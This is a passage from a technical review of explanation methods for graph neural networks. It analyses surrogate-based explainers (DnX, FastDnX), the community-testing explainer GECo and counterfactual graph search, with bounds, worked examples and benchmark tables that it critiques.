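Pereira and colleagues also prove a bound on how unfaithful an explanation can be. They use the measure of Agarwal and colleagues, averaged over the original neighbourhood of node $u$ and a set $\mathcal{K}$ of copies with noise in the features:

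$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|+1}\sum_{\mathcal{G}'}\left\|\Phi(\mathcal{G}')-\Phi(t(\mathcal{G}',\mathcal{E}))\right\|_2\;\le\;\gamma\left\|\Delta\tilde A_u^{L}\right\|_2+2\alpha$$

The function $t$ applies the mask. The first term on the right bounds the change in the copy's output. In this term, $\Delta\tilde A_u^L$ is the mask's change to node $u$'s row of $\tilde A^L$, and $\gamma$ depends on the copy's weights, the features and the noise. The second term accounts for the copying error, which must be at most $\alpha$.

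The proof compares the GNN with the copy on the unmasked graph, then the copy on the unmasked graph with the copy on the masked graph, and finally the copy with the GNN on the masked graph. The first and last steps each add $\alpha$. The theorem therefore needs $\alpha$ to hold on the noisy and masked graphs too, but DnX fits the copy only to the original graph, and a close match there doesn't show that it does.

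For example, suppose the GNN is the both-parts model, and its copy gives 0.90 for the full graph, the same as the GNN, and 0.85 for A alone. Keeping only A lowers the copy's probability by 0.05 but lowers the GNN's by 0.80, to 0.10. The copy's error on the masked graph is therefore 0.75, which DnX would not detect without querying the GNN again.

The first term can also be too large to be useful. In the row of three nodes, suppose a second class always has a logit of 0 and the explanation keeps only node 1. The copy's output changes by about 0.02, but even the tightest version of the bound in the proof allows 1.29. Two sets of probabilities can be at most about 1.41 apart, so the bound rules out very little even when the copy is perfect.

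In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) train their surrogate on masked graphs as well as ordinary ones. They show why this matters with a GCN that classified a graph correctly until they reduced the edge weights to 0.9 inside the motif and 0.3 outside it. Their method starts by finding important edges with gradients through the GNN, so it isn't a black-box explainer. A DnX user could similarly query the GNN on some perturbed graphs and add the results to the copy's training data.

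Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their surrogate and the original GNN have the same explanation. One condition is that each prediction has a unique explanation. The either-part example doesn't meet this condition because A and B are equally good explanations.

### Motifs: good explanations from a poor copy

Pereira and colleagues tested DnX on the six synthetic datasets from the PGM-Explainer paper, with four types of GNN. The table gives the percentage of ground-truth nodes that each method found, with FastDnX first and PGM-Explainer second.

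| Motifs | GCN | ARMA | Gated GNN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 99.6 / 97.9 | 100.0 / 99.3 | 99.6 / 98.6 | 99.6 / 60.2 |
| Houses in two communities | 95.4 / 92.2 | 95.2 / 67.5 | 93.5 / 69.4 | 94.7 / 84.5 |
| Grids | 93.9 / 88.6 | 94.7 / 86.8 | 94.0 / 86.8 | 93.9 / 68.4 |
| Bottles | 99.8 / 97.5 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 98.0 / 98.3 | 99.1 / 55.7 |
| Cycles on a tree | 87.3 / 94.1 | 87.1 / 95.0 | 76.8 / 94.1 | 75.2 / 89.3 |
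| Grids on a tree | 85.0 / 86.8 | 87.7 / 90.6 | 86.8 / 90.1 | 76.5 / 85.0 |

FastDnX wins 15 of the 16 comparisons on random base graphs, but PGM-Explainer wins all eight on trees. The slower DnX beats FastDnX in only three of the 24 comparisons, all on trees.

On the random base graphs, FastDnX's accuracy varies by less than two percentage points between types of GNN. This may mean only that its explanations depend little on the GNN. Pereira and colleagues used each node's degree as its feature, and in these graphs the motif nodes have different degrees from the base nodes, so a linear model can easily separate them. On the trees, the degrees overlap more. The adjacency-matrix baseline, which never queries the GNN, did better than FastDnX on the GCN.

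The copy gave the same label as the GCN for 86.6% to 99.9% of nodes, depending on the dataset. Agreement was lowest on BA-Community, the dataset with houses in two communities, yet FastDnX and DnX gave the two best sets of GCN explanations there. Two of BA-Community's eight classes are for base nodes. The copy recognised almost all the base nodes but confused many of the motif classes with one another. The test explains only motif nodes and counts any node of the right motif as correct, so separating motif nodes from base nodes is enough for a high score. An explanation can therefore get a perfect score even if the copy and the GNN predict different classes, so it is worth checking that their predictions match for a node before using its DnX explanation.

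Even a close copy can miss what makes the original model predict well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied surrogates for regression networks, which predict a number. Some surrogates matched the network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

### Real networks and speed

DnX had the highest precision on the Bitcoin networks, where the candidates were accounts up to three steps away. For the top three accounts, it reached 95.8% on Bitcoin-Alpha and 94.8% on Bitcoin-OTC. FastDnX followed with 89.8% and 88.0%, and no other method exceeded 82.4%. However, the test counts only direct raters as correct, and powers of $\tilde A$ tend to give the most weight to nearby nodes. This could favour DnX whether or not the GNN relies on the direct raters.

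A fidelity test on the same networks avoids this problem because it runs the original GNN on the explanation alone. On Bitcoin-Alpha, leaving out half of the graph lowered the GNN's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points with FastDnX's explanations, 1.2 with DnX's, 10.2 with PGM-Explainer's and 14.8 with GNNExplainer's. The methods differed much less on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

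The fidelity results on the synthetic datasets look wrong. For cycles on a tree, DnX's score is −0.230 and GNNExplainer's is −0.810. By the paper's definition, these scores would mean that the GNN's accuracy rose by 23 and 81 percentage points, but it was already 97.8%. The signs may be reversed.

*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025) used explainers to decide which edges to delete from citation and co-authorship networks. Akkas averaged each edge's scores over all the explained nodes and removed the lowest-scoring edges. Using GNNShap, which he co-developed, he could remove 80% of Cora's edges with less than a 2% drop in accuracy. FastDnX generally did worse than GNNShap and about as well as the other explainers. It may have lost some precision because Akkas had to convert its node scores into edge scores.

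Speed is DnX's clearest advantage. Pereira and colleagues report that FastDnX was up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer, and over 40,000 times faster than PGM-Explainer on the Bitcoin networks. Training the copy of a GCN took between 3 and 32 seconds. This training must finish before the first explanation, but spread over 500 explanations, the 28 seconds for Bitcoin-Alpha add less than 0.06 seconds to each.

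The figure of 65,000 probably leaves out the training time. Training even the fastest copy takes about 0.003 seconds per node, averaged over all 1,020 nodes of its graph. If the figure included that time, GNNExplainer would take almost three minutes per explanation.

### Molecules

Pereira and colleagues don't expect DnX to work well on whole-graph predictions without changes, because SGC is much weaker than recent GNNs at classifying graphs. They suggest using more powerful linear models as copies.

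*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) tests DnX on this kind of task. The benchmark contains 50,000 molecules and seven tasks with known rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. It evaluates explainers with two metrics. The first is the share of molecules without the pattern in which no atom's score is an outlier, since no atom should stand out in them. The second applies to molecules with the pattern and is the ROC-AUC for ranking the pattern's atoms above the rest, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the tasks for a GIN.

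| | Pattern absent | Pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| PGM-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| DnX | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| FastDnX | 0.12 | 0.69 |

DnX and FastDnX have the lowest combined scores of all the node explainers tested on the GIN. On one of the hardest tasks, detecting any of 480 chemical patterns that cause false positives in drug screening, DnX scored 0.50 and FastDnX 0.44 when a pattern was present, no better than chance. For rings of more than six atoms, they scored 0.60 and 0.40.

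Proszewska and colleagues give two reasons to expect such results. First, DnX explains the linear copy rather than the GNN, so its explanations may be worse when a linear model can't reproduce the GNN's behaviour, as with rings. Second, a sum of atom scores can't express that something is missing. A molecule is boron-free because of all its atoms together, but a linear copy still gives them unequal scores.

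The outlier rule may exaggerate the second problem because it ignores the size of the scores. If every atom's score is close to zero, a score that differs only slightly from the rest can still count as an outlier. But this can't explain the poor results when the pattern is present. The GIN's mistakes can't explain them either, since counting only its correct predictions changed DnX's and FastDnX's scores by at most 0.03 on the two tasks where the GIN made the most errors.

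## GECo: testing each community of the graph on its own

DnX did badly on molecules, where the label often depends on a small group of atoms. *GECo* (Amato, Calderaro and colleagues, 2026) presents an explainer that tests such groups directly. It divides the graph into communities, which are sets of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph, and runs the GNN on each community alone. Amato and colleagues expect message passing to make a trained GNN respond strongly to the densely connected groups that matter for the class.

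GECo explains graph classifications in five steps:

1. Run the GNN on the whole graph and note the predicted class.
2. Divide the graph into communities.
3. Run the GNN on each community alone and record the probability of that class.
4. Take the mean or the median of these probabilities as a threshold.
5. Return all the nodes in communities whose probability exceeds the threshold.

GECo queries the model $k+1$ times for a graph with $k$ communities. The model has to accept fragments of a graph and return probabilities, but the user doesn't need to know how many layers it has. GECo can use either threshold. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation*, the 2024 preprint of the paper, used the mean in its experiments.

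### Finding the communities

GECo looks for the division with the highest modularity. For each community $i$, let $e_i$ be the share of the graph's edges that lie inside it, and $a_i$ the share of all edge ends that belong to its nodes. The modularity of the division is

$$Q=\sum_i\left(e_i-a_i^2\right)$$

If edges joined nodes at random but every node kept its degree, a share of about $a_i^2$ of the edges would fall inside community $i$, where $a_i$ is the community's share of edge ends. Modularity, $Q$, is the total excess over these expected shares. For example, two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges, three inside each triangle, and each triangle has half the edge ends. Treating the triangles as separate communities gives $Q=2(3/7-1/4)$, about 0.36. Treating the whole graph as one community gives 0.

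There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so GECo uses the greedy algorithm that Clauset, Newman and Moore describe in *Finding community structure in very large networks*. Every node starts as its own community, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two communities whose union raises $Q$ the most. Once no merger raises $Q$, no later one will, so that division is the best the algorithm can find, though not always the best possible. Clauset and colleagues used it to divide a network of 409,687 Amazon products into 1,684 communities, so dividing a molecule of 20 atoms takes almost no time.

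Maximizing modularity can miss small groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy show in *Resolution limit in community detection* that in a graph with $L$ edges, the division with the highest modularity $Q$ may merge two groups that each have fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal edges. This can happen even if all the nodes within each group are connected to each other and only one edge joins the two groups. In a ring of 30 such groups with five nodes each, merging neighboring groups into pairs raises $Q$ from 0.876 to 0.888.

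The molecules in GECo's tests have between 20 and 30 atoms on average and slightly more bonds than atoms, which puts this limit at three to four bonds. A benzene ring has six bonds, so the whole ring has a fair chance of forming a community with few other atoms. A carbonyl group, a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen, has only one bond. An atom with a single neighbour, such as fluorine, can never be a community of its own, because merging it with its neighbour's community always raises $Q$. GECo's explanations will therefore usually include extra atoms around a small chemical group. Amato and colleagues found that the choice of community detection algorithm made little difference to their results, but other algorithms may also struggle to isolate one or two atoms.

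### Two parts, tested one at a time

Suppose A, B and C in the small examples are communities. The table shows the probability for each community alone. It includes the exactly-one model, which gives 0.90 when A and B are both present or both absent, and 0.10 otherwise.

| | A alone | B alone | C alone | Mean | GECo keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-part example | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 | A and B |
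| Both-parts example | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | nothing |
| Exactly-one model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | C |

GECo gets the either-part example right with four queries. SubgraphX returned only one of the two parts, and removing one part at a time almost missed both. The median would not have worked here because it is 0.85, and neither A nor B exceeds it.

In the both-parts example, no community's score exceeds the mean, so the explanation is empty. A real GNN would rarely give three identical probabilities, so small differences would usually determine which communities GECo returns. With scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, it would return C alone, which has no effect on the prediction. In the exactly-one model, GECo returns C even without such differences. C on its own gives the original 0.90, so this explanation has a perfect Fid− of 0, but its Fid+ is also 0.

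A user can spot the problem in the both-parts example from the recorded probabilities. If the whole graph gets 0.90 and no community gets more than 0.12, then no single community is enough for the prediction. The threshold doesn't show this because it is the mean of the communities' scores, so it only compares them with one another. Unless all the scores are equal, GECo keeps at least one community and drops at least one. With scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60, it would drop two communities that each support the predicted class.

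A relative threshold can also help when no single community would produce the predicted class alone. Suppose a model needs both A and B, but either one makes it slightly more confident, so that A and B each score 0.30 and a third community scores 0.10. GECo correctly keeps A and B because their scores are above the mean of 0.23.

### Fluoride-Carbonyl

In Fluoride-Carbonyl, one of the datasets that Amato and colleagues used, a molecule is positive only if it contains both a fluorine and a carbonyl group. If a GNN has learned this rule exactly and the two groups are in different communities, each community should get a low probability of being positive when tested alone. GECo would then return nothing or select communities based on small differences in probability. This is an inference from the algorithm, and no published experiment tests it directly.

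The results are consistent with it but don't confirm it. GECo's average overlap with the ground truth on this dataset is 0.038, barely above the 0.034 for randomly selected atoms. But the overlap would be low even if GECo always kept the right two communities. With about five atoms in each, the three ground-truth atoms would make up only 30% of the explanation. On Alkane-Carbonyl, which also requires two groups, GECo scored 0.066 against 0.041 for random selection, and Amato and colleagues show a molecule in which it marked two unconnected groups. The GCN may respond partly to each group there, as in the example with scores of 0.30.

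### The tests

Amato and colleagues tested GECo on a GCN with three layers, followed by an average over the nodes and a linear classifier. They made six synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 or 1,500 graphs, by attaching a motif to a random base graph of 25 nodes. The motif (a house, cycle, wheel or grid) determines the class. Dataset names start with "ba" if the base graphs have a few highly connected nodes, and with "er" if their edges are placed at random. The other four datasets each contain 1,125 to 12,000 molecules with known explanations.

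The researchers repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of each dataset into training and test graphs. They compared GECo with PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and TAGE, a trained explainer that uses the GNN's embeddings. They also compared it with a random mask that selects each node with a probability of one half.

Their fidelity scores count how often the GNN goes from a correct label to an incorrect one, or the reverse. Overlap is the Jaccard index. These are the full results for one synthetic dataset and one molecular dataset:

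| | ba_house_cycle: Fid+ | ba_house_cycle: Fid− | ba_house_cycle: overlap | Benzene: Fid+ | Benzene: Fid− | Benzene: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.411 | 0.410 | 0.145 | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.111 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.270 | 0.436 | 0.089 | 0.219 | 0.243 | 0.085 |
| PGExplainer | 0.217 | 0.459 | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.504 | 0.048 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.478 | 0.257 | 0.190 | 0.499 | 0.106 | 0.143 |
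| SubgraphX | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.269 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.133 |
| TAGE | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.132 | 0.507 | 0.132 | 0.184 |
| GECo | 0.929 | 0.000 | 0.305 | 0.710 | 0.015 | 0.236 |

GECo leads on all three measures in both datasets. The next table compares it with the random mask and the best competing method on the other eight datasets.

| | Fid+: GECo | Fid+: random | Fid+: best rival | Overlap: GECo | Overlap: random | Overlap: best rival |
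|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| er_house_cycle | 0.791 | 0.368 | 0.471 (GNNExplainer) | 0.391 | 0.154 | 0.265 (PGExplainer) |
| ba_cycle_wheel | 0.607 | 0.297 | 0.499 (TAGE) | 0.553 | 0.172 | 0.380 (SubgraphX) |
| er_cycle_wheel | 0.866 | 0.348 | 0.466 (TAGE) | 0.407 | 0.170 | 0.263 (SubgraphX) |
| ba_cycle_wheel_grid | 0.887 | 0.467 | 0.664 (GNNExplainer) | 0.561 | 0.185 | 0.527 (SubgraphX) |
| er_cycle_wheel_grid | 0.915 | 0.520 | 0.648 (TAGE) | 0.510 | 0.185 | 0.378 (SubgraphX) |
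| Mutagenicity | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.640 (GNNExplainer) | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.054 (TAGE) |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.615 | 0.173 | 0.588 (TAGE) | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.058 (PGExplainer) |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.325 (TAGE) | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.045 (PGExplainer) |

GECo has the best Fid− on all ten datasets, never above 0.021. Its results are weaker on Fid+ for Mutagenicity, where even the random mask scores better, and on overlap for Fluoride-Carbonyl, where three other methods score better. It also has the best robust fidelity on most datasets, a version of the fidelity scores intended to reduce the effect of distribution shift.

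GECo's good Fid− is partly a result of how it selects communities. It runs each one alone, which is close to the test behind Fid−, but it doesn't check what happens when those nodes are removed. On Mutagenicity, GECo's explanations almost always preserved the GCN's answer (Fid− of 0.004), but removing them changed whether the answer was correct in fewer than half of the molecules. This may be because the communities GECo left out, which scored below the mean, were often enough for the same prediction.

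### Losing to a random mask

On ba_house_cycle, the random mask has a higher Fid+ than PGM-Explainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. It beats the first two on all ten datasets and SubgraphX on eight. Taken at face value, this would mean that three well-known explainers are worse than chance at finding the parts of a graph that the GCN's prediction depends on.

A more likely reason is that the random mask removes about half of the graph, which often changes the prediction whatever the mask contains. An explainer that returns five nodes out of 30 removes much less. The main comparison doesn't appear to give every method the same number of nodes, although Amato and colleagues separately report that GECo balances sparsity and fidelity well.

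GECo's explanations may be large. The graphs in ba_house_cycle have about 30 nodes, of which five or six form the motif. If the explanations usually contain the whole motif, an overlap of 0.305 means they average about 18 nodes, which is more than the random mask contains. Some of GECo's lead on Fid+ could then come from removing more of the graph.

Another problem is that the average overlap on Benzene seems to include molecules with no benzene ring. The task is to tell whether a molecule contains one, and molecules without a ring have an empty ground truth, so their overlap is always zero. A random half of a 21-atom molecule should overlap with a six-atom ring by about 0.23 on average, but the random mask scored 0.111 over all molecules. So roughly half of the test molecules contain a ring, and GECo's overlap on those is probably close to 0.5, twice the published average.

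Removing atoms can't create a benzene ring, so a GCN that had learned the rule would change its answer only on molecules that have one, and no explainer could have a Fid+ much above 0.5. GECo's Fid+ is 0.71, so in at least a fifth of the molecules the change must come from the GCN's mistakes, either on the original molecule or on what remained of it. By the same estimate, at most a quarter of the molecules in Fluoride-Carbonyl are positive, yet GECo's Fid+ there is 0.615. A high Fid+ on these datasets therefore partly reflects how badly the GCN classifies molecules with atoms removed.

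The published Fid− of 0.127 for PGM-Explainer on ba_cycle_wheel_grid is probably a typing error. It is the same as the method's overlap, and the method's characterization score implies a Fid− of about 0.57.

The rival explainers' settings also affect the comparison. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) tested several of the same explainers on Benzene and kept the top 25% of nodes for each. SubgraphX had an overlap of 0.371, nearly three times its score in the GECo study and well above GECo's 0.236. PGM-Explainer and PGExplainer also scored higher than in the GECo study, with 0.154 and 0.169. The two studies used different GNNs, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that GECo would keep its lead against well-tuned rivals.

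### Speed

GECo took about 18 seconds to explain the Benzene molecules. PGM-Explainer and TAGE took about 130 seconds, and SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer each took more than 700. On ba_cycle_wheel, GECo took less than 3 seconds, TAGE about 7 and SubgraphX over 100.

GECo is fast because it makes few queries. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that modularity can reach its highest value in a graph with about $\sqrt{L}$ communities, where $L$ is the number of edges. For a molecule with 22 bonds, that is about five communities, so an explanation takes around six queries, compared with up to 960,000 for SubgraphX. At ten queries per second, GECo would need less than a second per molecule.

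The figure for SubgraphX is surprisingly low, however. The test set has 2,400 molecules, so if 700 seconds covers all of them, SubgraphX took about 0.3 seconds per molecule. Yuan and colleagues reported 77.8 seconds for molecules of similar size. Faster hardware is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Amato and colleagues may have run SubgraphX with far fewer iterations or samples, which would also help explain its poor fidelity.

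All of GECo's results come from GCNs that average the node embeddings. Averaging suits the method because 25 other nodes dilute a motif's signal in the whole graph, but not when the motif's community is tested alone. If a GNN sums its embeddings instead, larger communities will tend to produce larger sums, and a community's size could influence its score as much as its content.

### Removing the groups instead

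*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also divides the graph into groups, but scores each group by removing it from the whole graph. The grouping is meant to capture bonds that act together, such as those in a nitro group.

SeeExplainer groups the nodes without using modularity. It picks the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most edges as centres, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and assigns the other nodes to them by searching outwards along the edges. It then keeps splitting a group in two as long as the halves' edge-to-node ratios add up to more than the whole group's ratio. Finally, it tests the effect of removing each group and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose removal lowers the GNN's output by more than removing a single edge does on average. Calculating that average takes one query for every edge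 in the graph, so SeeExplainer needs several times as many queries as GECo on a typical molecule.

Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten datasets with both a GCN and a GIN. It had a higher Fid+ minus Fid− than all six competing methods in every test, but GECo was not one of them. On Mutagenicity with the GCN, for example, SeeExplainer scored 87.7% and the next best method scored 57.7%. Explanation size is also a problem for the comparison, because the competing methods had to leave out between 50% and 90% of each graph, while SeeExplainer's explanation is the same at every sparsity level and can be as large as its threshold allows.

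An explainer could also combine the two tests by running the model on each group alone and then on the graph with that group removed. The table shows both results for each small example, where B is the same as A.

| | A alone | C alone | Fall without A | Fall without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-part example | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both-parts example | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Exactly-one model | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |

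No two rows are the same, so the combined test distinguishes all three models. It takes $2k+1$ queries for $k$ communities, or 11 for a molecule with five. It would still fail if a prediction needed any two of three similar groups, because each group alone would get a low probability and removing any one would not change the prediction.

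## Counterfactual search: finding a small change that flips the prediction

When a prediction needs any two of three similar groups, removing just one group doesn't change it. An explainer that keeps removing groups until the prediction changes would find that two must be removed. The result would be a counterfactual explanation, which is a version of the input changed as little as possible to make the model put it in a different class.

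Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, define the ideal counterfactual in terms of edges. If $E$ is the graph's set of edges and $f$ gives the model's label, it is

$$E^*=\arg\min_{E':\,f(E')\neq f(E)}|E\,\triangle\,E'|$$

The set $E\,\triangle\,E'$ contains the edges that are in one graph but not the other, so its size is the number of edges to add or remove. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a patient's brain network as autistic, but removing one edge and adding another changes the label to typically developed.

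The parts that must be removed to change a prediction can differ from the parts needed to keep it. In the either-part example, A alone is enough to keep the prediction, but both A and B must be removed to change it. In the both-parts example, both parts are needed to keep the prediction, but removing either one changes it. Fid+ also measures the effect of a removal, but a counterfactual has to be small and can include additions.

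Adding edges matters when a prediction depends on something missing. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. One more connection would get her approved, while removing edges can't. An explainer that only highlights parts of her existing network can't show this.

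### Searching out and back

Abrate and Bonchi's bidirectional search needs only the predicted label. It edits the graph until the label flips, then undoes as many edits as it can while keeping the label flipped. They designed it for brain networks, where nodes are brain regions and edges join regions whose activity is strongly correlated. With 116 regions there are 6,670 possible edges, far too many to try every combination.

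The blind version of the search uses only the graph and the model. It changes five edges at random, queries the model, and repeats until the label flips. Each change is equally likely to be an addition or a removal, because otherwise the search would mostly add edges. It never changes the same edge twice.

In the second phase, the search undoes a random batch of edits and queries the model again. If the prediction stays flipped, the next batch is one edit larger. Otherwise, it is one edit smaller. Once the batch size reaches one, the search sets aside each edit that it can't undo without reversing the flip, but it reconsiders them all after its next success. It stops when it has no edits left to try, or after 2,000 queries in either phase.

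The data-driven version also uses a set of labelled brain networks, such as the training data. For each edge in the graph, it counts the networks with the predicted label that contain that edge and subtracts the number with the other label that contain it. For a missing edge, it reverses the subtraction. Edges with higher results are more likely to be chosen, so the search tends to remove edges typical of the predicted class and add edges typical of the other. The published formula uses the same weighting when the search undoes edits to move back towards the original graph. This seems counterproductive, because the search then tends to undo the edits that did most to flip the label.

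These counts only make sense if every graph has the same nodes. That can be true of brain networks, where node 17 can be the same region in every brain, but not of molecules, where atom 17 has no fixed meaning. *GRETEL* (2022), a framework for testing counterfactual explainers, lists this assumption for the blind version too, although that version never compares one graph with another.

### Two parts, removed and restored

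Suppose the explainer removes one part at a time in the order C, A, B, and the label flips when $v$ falls below 0.5. In the either-part example, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Parts present | $v$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove C | A, B | 0.90 | No flip |
| Remove A | B | 0.85 | No flip |
| Remove B | none | 0.10 | The label flips |
| Restore C | C | 0.10 | The flip survives, so C stays |
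| Restore A | A, C | 0.85 | The flip is lost, so A goes again |
| Restore B | B, C | 0.85 | The flip is lost, so B goes again |

The answer is {A, B}, after six queries beyond the one that gave the original prediction.

In the both-parts example, the search removes C and then A, and the label flips on the second query. Restoring C leaves the label flipped, but then restoring A brings back the original graph, so the answer is {A}. If the search had removed B before A, the answer would have been {B}. A chemist who sees only one of these answers learns that removing that part is enough to flip the label, but not that removing the other part would also work.

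Repeating the search in random orders would show her that there is a choice between A and B. Each would appear in about half of the answers, whereas in the either-part example both would appear in every answer. Abrate and Bonchi propose a similar procedure that produces perhaps 1,000 counterfactuals for one graph and scores each edge by how often it appears in them. Unlike Shapley values, these frequencies differ between the two examples.

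The search returns {A} or {B} for the both-parts example and for the exactly-one model, so its result doesn't distinguish them. In the exactly-one model, removing both A and B brings back the original 0.90, but the search doesn't get that far because the label flips after one removal. One more query, with both parts removed, would distinguish the two models.

The set of edits that the search returns is minimal only in the sense that undoing any one of them reverses the flip. Suppose a model predicts a label only when the graph contains part D and at least one of parts A and B. If the search removes A and then B, the label flips, and restoring either part brings the original label back. The search returns {A, B}, although removing D alone would have been enough.

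Another weakness is that progress can't be measured from the label until it flips. If the model returns probabilities, an explainer could try the edits that most lower the probability of the original label, which would steer the explainer away from C in the either-part example.

### How small the changes are

Abrate and Bonchi tested the search on brain networks from 101 children, 49 of them with autism, and from 520 people in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. None of their four classifiers was a GNN. Each one turned a network into a short list of numbers, then classified it with a standard method such as nearest neighbours. These are the medians for the blind version on the autism data:

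| How the classifier represents a network | Edits | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 | 141 |
| Contrast Subgraphs | 9 | 157 |
| Graph2Vec | 34 | 182 |
| Sub2Vec | 134 | 300 |

By comparison, the closest real brain network in the other class differed from the original by about 1,000 edges on average. In a test on the Contrast Subgraphs classifier, the data-driven version found changes of similar size with fewer queries.

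Abrate and Bonchi could work out the best possible counterfactual for a linear version of that classifier, and the search's answers were on average 1.83 edits away from it. But this classifier only counts the edges within two sets of brain regions, so the effect of an edit on its score doesn't depend on the other edits. A GNN can combine edges in more complicated ways, which makes it easier for the search to get stuck with an unnecessarily large change.

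Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, ran both versions on three datasets. On the autism data, the blind version always flipped the label, with about 10 edits and 348 queries. Its other results suggest faults in the software:

- On Tree-Cycles, the model checks whether a graph contains a cycle, and adding or removing one edge is usually enough to flip the label. The answers averaged 57 edits, although undoing edits one at a time should have left only one or two.
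- On BBBP, the dataset of molecules that may cross into the brain, the search never flipped the label of a GCN. Randomly changing 5% of the possible edges flipped it for 85% of the molecules. The search's answers contained no edits at all, so the software had apparently returned the original molecules.

The data-driven version didn't finish on BBBP within two days. These tests therefore say little about how well bidirectional search works on GNNs.

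Even a few edge edits can be hard to interpret if they are scattered across the graph. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (Abrate et al., 2023) adapts the search to edit whole triangles or cliques (groups of nodes that are all connected to one another).

### What gradients add

*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) presents XPlore, which uses the model's gradients to choose its edits. It builds on CF-GNNExplainer, which multiplies the adjacency matrix by an adjustable mask. The mask can remove edges but not add them, because a missing edge is a zero in the matrix and stays zero when multiplied. XPlore instead adjusts the adjacency matrix itself, along with the node features.

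At each step, XPlore rounds the matrix entries to 0 or 1, runs the model on the resulting graph, and back-propagates the loss

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\beta L_{\text{dist}}$$

The first term pushes the prediction away from the original class until the label flips. The second penalises distance from the original graph, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Because rounding has no useful gradient, XPlore back-propagates as if it had not rounded the entries. It takes 50 steps and returns the closest counterfactual it found.

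The main benefit is that one backward pass estimates the effect of every possible edit. For a brain network with 116 regions, a black-box explainer would need 6,670 queries just to test each edge once. The gradient is only an estimate because it describes the effect of a very small change to an entry, not of adding or removing a whole edge.

XPlore, which uses gradients to search for counterfactuals, had the highest or joint-highest validity (the share of inputs whose label the explainer flips) on 17 of 18 graph-classification datasets. On BBBP, its validity was 82%, against 25% for the next best method. It usually found a counterfactual in fewer than 15 model calls. However, its changes were often very large, and on BBBP they averaged 2.2 times the size of the original molecule.

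### The 2026 comparison

In September 2026, a study compared several recent counterfactual explainers, most of which can both add and remove edges. For graph classification, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, tested five methods:

- CF² only removes edges.
- D4Explainer generates counterfactuals with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic graphs.
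- RSGG-CE trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its graphs from real ones.
- GIST starts from a known graph in another class and works back towards the input.
- GCFExplainer looks for counterfactuals that apply to many graphs at once.

They also included a baseline called Random, which, despite its name, searches systematically through all combinations of up to two removals and two additions until the label flips. It needs only queries. Prado-Romero and colleagues list GCFExplainer as needing neither gradients nor embeddings.

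Four of the seven datasets were synthetic, with known motifs. The others were BBBP and two collections of sentences or tweets. Besides validity, the number of edits and run time, the researchers measured how far the model's confidence fell, how many edits were necessary, and how many touched the motif. The table gives results for one synthetic dataset and BBBP. Run times are per graph and exclude training.

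| | BA-2Motifs: validity | BA-2Motifs: edits | BA-2Motifs: seconds | BBBP: validity | BBBP: edits | BBBP: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 43.4 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 16.8 | 11.4 |
| CF² | 0.79 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| D4Explainer | 0.88 | 36.7 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.96 | 8.5 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
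| GIST | 0.57 | 29.6 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 28.0 | 0.1 |

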